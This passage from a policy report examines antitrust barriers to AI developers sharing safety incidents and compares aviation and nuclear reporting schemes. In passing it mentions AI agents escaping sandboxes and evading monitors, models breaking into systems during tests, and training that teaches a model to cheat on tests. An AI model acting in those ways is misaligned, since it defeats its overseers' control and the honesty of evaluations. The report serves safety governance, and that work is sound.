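- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of those risks, or that one of the four countries directs.

The bill would also protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. Latta's earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, put sharing and delay in separate clauses, so Congress could protect sharing without protecting delay.

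The conditions are strict. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk, and it would need internal controls on how its staff use the information they receive. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, adds that companies must give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. Schnabel and Crane describe the notice as a condition for coordinated delays, so a simple warning between engineers probably would not require it. A court could still stop conduct that is likely to increase the risks.

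The bill's clause on losing the ability to oversee or switch off AI matters most for sharing incident lessons. It would probably cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and evades its monitors. An ordinary jailbreak, or a near miss caused by a badly configured network, might not create a large enough risk to qualify. The bill would therefore add the least certainty for sharing lessons from these lesser incidents, which already carries the least legal risk.

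The bill was not law when opponents of a slowdown went to court on 18 September. The House version had gone to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

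Google and the Software & Information Industry Association support the bill. Schnabel and Crane also support it, and they have a stake in it because they developed a similar proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors' offices. They argue that guidance alone would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits, and that smaller developers need protection most because they have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the FMF.

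Most of the opposition concerns antitrust exemptions for a coordinated slowdown, rather than for sharing incidents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Three days later FTC chair Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation can keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption, which was also for a coordinated slowdown, as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

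Some critics also worry about technical cooperation. Singh warns that Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to use its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws, could become a front for a cartel, and recommends that its members seek a business review letter. The concern is reasonable for a closed group whose members get early access to a powerful model, but it applies less to a warning that the sender would give any developer.

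*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, reports the views of a panel of antitrust specialists who were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, and one noted that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Because the Chamber's question was about releases, their answers are not evidence that they would object to protecting the exchange of incident reports.

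The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is also about a slowdown. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, of agreeing to improve their models more slowly than competition would require. They rely on public statements, including Amodei's essay and the other companies' supportive replies, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. No court had certified the case as a class action by 3 October, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

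The case could still make companies more cautious about ordinary safety work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. They also cite OpenAI's statement about its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If safety contacts can serve as evidence of an agreement to slow down, lawyers have a reason to keep those contacts few and formal. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping technical exchanges separate from any discussion of the pace of development and by recording what their staff discussed.

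### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to joint action by developers, but it gives them little reason to stay silent about a failure. It also slows contact between engineers. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often privately cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns, and that in-house lawyers cannot confidently let researchers contact counterparts at other companies directly. These accounts are more credible because the antitrust agencies found a similar reluctance to share cybersecurity information in 2014.

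But the companies have found ways to cooperate when they wanted to, as the FMF's exchange and the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic show. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the antitrust lawyer Miller, concludes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In March 2026 a White House official urged enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). That lowers the risk of federal enforcement but not the risk of private lawsuits.

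A developer can also publish its account of an incident without making an agreement with a rival. Antitrust law therefore does not explain Google's delay in disclosing its models' break-ins. A company that blames antitrust for its silence should be able to name the item it could not share and explain why removing commercial details would not have solved the problem. If it wants a permanent sharing arrangement, it should also be able to show that it has asked the Justice Department for a business review letter.

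### What companies have reason to keep confidential

Publishing an account avoids most of the antitrust risk but makes confidentiality harder, since attackers, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read it. Each concern has a remedy, at a price:

| Concern | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Show the full evidence to an independent evaluator and publish the conclusions | Readers cannot check the analysis themselves |
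| Details that help attackers | Give working exploits only to those who can fix the flaw, and publish them later | Developers outside the group stay exposed for longer |
| Users' privacy | Remove personal data or recreate the failure with invented data | The work takes time and may remove the cause of the failure from view |
| Use of candid reports in lawsuits or by regulators | Create a safe harbour that limits use of the report as evidence | Injured people may find it harder to prove their case |

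METR's November 2026 assessment shows how much a company may want to withhold. METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and concluded that most of a recent speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals could add to the risk, but the redactions also match Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. METR at least told readers that important evidence was missing. Evaluators who review incidents need the same freedom to say what a company removed and how much it matters to the conclusions.

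Developers can often share the lesson from an incident without the details that would help attackers. OpenAI's preliminary notice about the Hugging Face breach was enough to prompt Anthropic's review. A developer can tell everyone which kind of control failed and how to check for the fault, and withhold the working attack until others have had time to repair their systems.

Privacy matters most when the evidence includes users' conversations. For distillation, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints of what users typed. Companies can compare these fingerprints without showing each other the text. However, with standard hashing, even a small change in wording produces a different fingerprint, so the method finds only exact copies.

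Legal exposure is the hardest problem because the most useful parts of a report are often the most damaging. Another developer could use OpenAI's account of its on-call staff's mistake in June to change who has the authority to halt a test, but a plaintiff could use the same passage to argue negligence. A narrow safe harbour could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs and messages available as evidence. Plaintiffs would have to do more work, but a careless company would not escape liability simply by reporting its failure.

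De-identification, or removing details that show who sent a report or which company it concerns, offers less protection here than in a large industry because the FMF has only six members and a distinctive model or test could easily identify the sender. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies' submissions from public disclosure, according to a summary in PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. That could keep a company's notice to the Justice Department out of the press, but it would not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

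## How aviation and nuclear power share lessons, and what carries over

Aviation and nuclear power have both spent decades dealing with the fact that a candid report can hurt the person or company that writes it. Both industries built their sharing schemes after accidents that somebody could have warned about. Aviation concentrated on getting people to report, while US nuclear operators concentrated on making one another act on reports. AI developers can borrow from both, though a lesson about an AI model is sometimes worth more to a competitor than a lesson about an airliner or a reactor.

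### Two accidents with earlier warnings

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, while it was still 44 miles away in bad weather. The crew thought this allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet, although their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. The plane hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend and the unclear air traffic control procedures that led to it (*Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia*, 1975).

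About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. United learned of it through an anonymous safety programme. The NTSB welcomed the programme in a passage that US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reproduces. United and the Dulles tower agreed that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out, and United notified its own pilots. But it saw no need to make recommendations to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The warning therefore did not reach TWA. The FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently, but had not resolved the confusion.

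The warnings before the Three Mile Island accident travelled further. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. A rising water level in one part of the system misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

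On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, but this time the leak lasted more than two hours and the reactor core was badly damaged. The two events began almost identically, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier event.

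Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joe Kelly, suggested warning customers, but a colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied sarcastically that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who led the work on emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978, according to Devanney's *A Little Background*. The company sent plants no new instructions in the 13 months before the accident. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had spotted the danger in January 1978, but the NRC did not alert plants either. An engineer at another power company sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply.

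United had no channel for sending its warning to other airlines. The Davis-Besse warning reached both the supplier and the regulator, but neither made sure it reached the people operating the reactors. AI developers were better informed in July 2026, when Irregular, their shared testing supplier, told four customers about the break-ins within days.

### How aviation gets people to report

The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no enforcement power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

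1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an event or hazard on a NASA form. Airlines may also send copies of reports from their internal systems.
2. NASA screens the report. It forwards accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For other reports, NASA returns the strip that carries the reporter's identity, stamped with the time, and keeps no copy. Until then, analysts can use it to contact the reporter with questions.
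4. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. They include retired controllers and mechanics, and both active and retired pilots, according to NASA.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix an urgent hazard. It also adds selected reports to a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA may not use these reports, or information derived from them, to take enforcement action, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still learn of a violation from another source and record it. Even then, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

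- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.
- The reporter can prove that they filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Pilots therefore have a reason to report their own mistakes quickly, but a report does not excuse recklessness. The FAA says nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

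By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received fewer, 8,846, over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA does not verify the reports and leaves the authorities to investigate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The totals cannot show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

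In February, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) issued about one alert for every 250 reports it received, so a reporting system can handle many minor events if it has enough expert staff to screen them. This weakens the argument by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) that broad duties to report near misses would make useful signals hard to find. But ASRS is voluntary, so its record doesn't show whether compulsory reports would be as candid.

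### Pooling data from competing airlines

ASRS depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines routine recordings from aircraft with employees' reports and government data. ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 participating operators, according to the program.

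Airlines send their raw data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, rather than to one another. MITRE keeps each company's data confidential, calculates combined results and may use the data only for purposes set by the programme's executive board, according to the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013). Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their safety performance with an anonymous industry average.

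The pooled data has led to specific changes. In 2009 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, adopted measures based on an ASIAS study of cockpit terrain warnings. In 2014 it adopted measures based entirely on pooled data, before any accident or incident had prompted them. In 2022 ASIAS helped assess the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways at Denver, and the airport adopted a slightly angled approach path. That change completed a decade-long effort, so pooled data cannot replace a quick warning.

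The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows that an industry can collect data and still miss the danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters using two nearby helicopter routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it adequately or act in time.

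NTSB staff found that before the midair crash in DC, the FAA had largely reviewed close calls one at a time, looking for broken rules rather than a pattern. Managers had also often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people from FAA penalties when they file a report, but it can't stop managers from discouraging them.

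### How nuclear operators make one another act

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The industry funds it, power company executives sit on its board, and a council drawn mainly from outside the industry advises the board, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

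Plants report their equipment failures and operating errors to INPO. Its analysts look for events that could happen elsewhere, and INPO issues recommendations for the most important ones. Every member must respond to these recommendations, and inspectors later check what it has done. Each plant would therefore have someone responsible for acting on a warning like the one from Davis-Besse.

The inspections, which INPO calls evaluations, are unusually thorough. INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spend two weeks watching a site at work and examining its data. They report its strengths and weaknesses, and its managers reply with a written plan to fix the problems. Each year, in a closed session, the industry's chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Because the ratings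 are confidential, the pressure to improve comes from peers rather than the public.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

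Operators also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a company's premiums even though the public never sees the rating. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, operators must also help pay for damage from another company's accident if it exceeds that company's own cover. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that this shared liability led the industry to create INPO, and that a plant could hardly get insurance without joining, which would make membership voluntary mainly in a formal sense.

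The law also helps INPO keep its reports private. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sought reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC on condition that they stay confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is exempt from public records requests if the provider would not ordinarily release it. In 2019 the Supreme Court took a similarly broad view of confidential business information in another case.

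An AI developer that voluntarily sends an incident report to a federal agency could make the same argument. But these rulings cover only requests for government records, not demands for documents in a lawsuit. Confidentiality also prevents the public from judging whether INPO is strict enough.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, had less influence over its members than INPO. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reviewed plants only about every six years, paid little attention to their design and had no equivalent of INPO's link between ratings and insurance. After Fukushima, its members agreed to broader reviews every four years, including emergency preparedness and aspects of design. A stronger WANO might still have missed the tsunami danger, but it would have had more chances to raise it.

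Start-ups building new kinds of reactor are now testing INPO's reach. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The FMF has a similar gap in its membership.

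### Evidence that the schemes prevent accidents

Both industries became safer after they began sharing lessons, but other changes happened at the same time. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA credits this system and its successor with helping to cut the rate of such crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. ASRS began in the same period, so we can't tell from the fall in crashes how much ASRS contributed.

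ASIAS cannot have caused the 83 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team reported in 2007, because ASIAS only started that year. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable". Specific changes that began with shared data, such as the new approach at Denver, are better evidence. They show that sharing altered how people fly, though not how many crashes it prevented.

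The nuclear record is equally hard to interpret. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, credits two decades of improvement to the companies' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and rules that focus on the greatest risks. Every US plant belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so researchers have no comparable plants without INPO. INPO also failed to catch the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

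The schemes probably help, because they fix communication failures that contributed to known accidents. But the evidence doesn't show that INPO would work without a regulator that can shut down a plant, or that ASRS would work without the FAA's power to change the rules.

### How far the comparison holds

AI developers already have channels for sharing lessons, but much less protects the person who reports, and little obliges other companies to respond.

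| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives reports** | NASA for individuals' reports, MITRE for airlines' data | INPO in the US, WANO internationally | FMF members for voluntary sharing, public authorities for required reports |
| **What protects the reporter** | De-identification, limits on enforcement and a conditional waiver of penalties | Confidential reports and ratings | FMF confidentiality terms, which are not public, and exemptions from some public records laws |
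| **Who analyses them** | NASA's analysts, MITRE and joint industry groups | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly the companies themselves, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| **What makes others act** | FAA rules and jointly agreed safety measures | Required answers, inspections, chief executives and insurance costs | Mostly each company's own judgement |
| **How much a report reveals to competitors** | Little, after de-identification | A plant's weaknesses, but little of commercial value | Anything from a faulty setting to a valuable training method |

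The most serious objection to copying these schemes is that commercial conditions differ. Nuclear plants seldom compete directly for customers, and many sell power in separate regions or at prices set by regulators. One plant gains almost no competitive advantage from knowing how another mishandled a valve. Airlines compete hard, but they fly similar aircraft into the same airports. A pilot can explain a misunderstood clearance without revealing anything about fares or future routes.

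An AI company may have to give away more than an airline or a nuclear operator when it shares a safety lesson. Suppose a developer finds that a new training method makes its model much better at programming but also teaches it to cheat on tests. To fix the same fault, a rival may need to know which part of the training caused it, and that information could also help the rival build a model that programs better. Removing the company's name would not solve this, because the method itself is valuable.

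Commercial secrecy is a good reason to limit what a company says about training, but not to withhold an operational warning. A developer could explain the open internet connection or the mishandled alert of summer 2026 without revealing how it trains its models.

INPO's inspections would be harder for AI developers to copy than its event reports. A nuclear engineer can spend two weeks at another plant without learning much that would help her employer win customers. A researcher inspecting a rival AI company could learn about its unreleased models and training methods, and might remember them long after signing a confidentiality agreement. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem but would lack some of the practical knowledge that makes INPO's visiting engineers useful.

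Removing identifying details also protects six FMF members less than it protects thousands of pilots. A neutral organisation could still combine simple counts from the companies, as MITRE does for airlines, but averages from six companies reveal more about each one than averages from 220 operators.

AI developers also lack the nuclear industry's shared liability. After a serious accident at one company, its rivals would not automatically have to help pay for the damage, and they might win its customers. Without some other source of pressure, peer criticism is likely to have less influence on AI developers than it has at INPO.

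### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed applying aviation's approach to AI internationally. On 28 October 2026, at an online meeting involving 22 countries and the European Commission, he called for a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would test what works before considering a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

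The proposal borrows aviation's practice of studying near misses as well as incidents. Wong noted that businesses and governments using AI also see serious failures that existing laws may not require anyone to report. Accepting reports from these users would add evidence that developers lack or have chosen not to publish, much as ASRS accepts reports from mechanics and flight attendants as well as airlines.

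Wong has not yet proposed the protections that made ASRS work. His outline has no neutral body to receive reports, no relief from penalties and no requirement that anyone act on a warning. The exchange would also run between countries, so a lesson would reach a rival developer only if a government passed it on.

Aviation offers a precedent for working out such details, but the process was slow. In the Asia-Pacific region, a nine-month study supported sharing safety data between countries. MITRE and the Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, then spent several years developing a framework for a demonstration project, according to MITRE. Governments could start a trial of AI incident sharing sooner if they began with a few types of event, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and left the broader definition of an incident for later.
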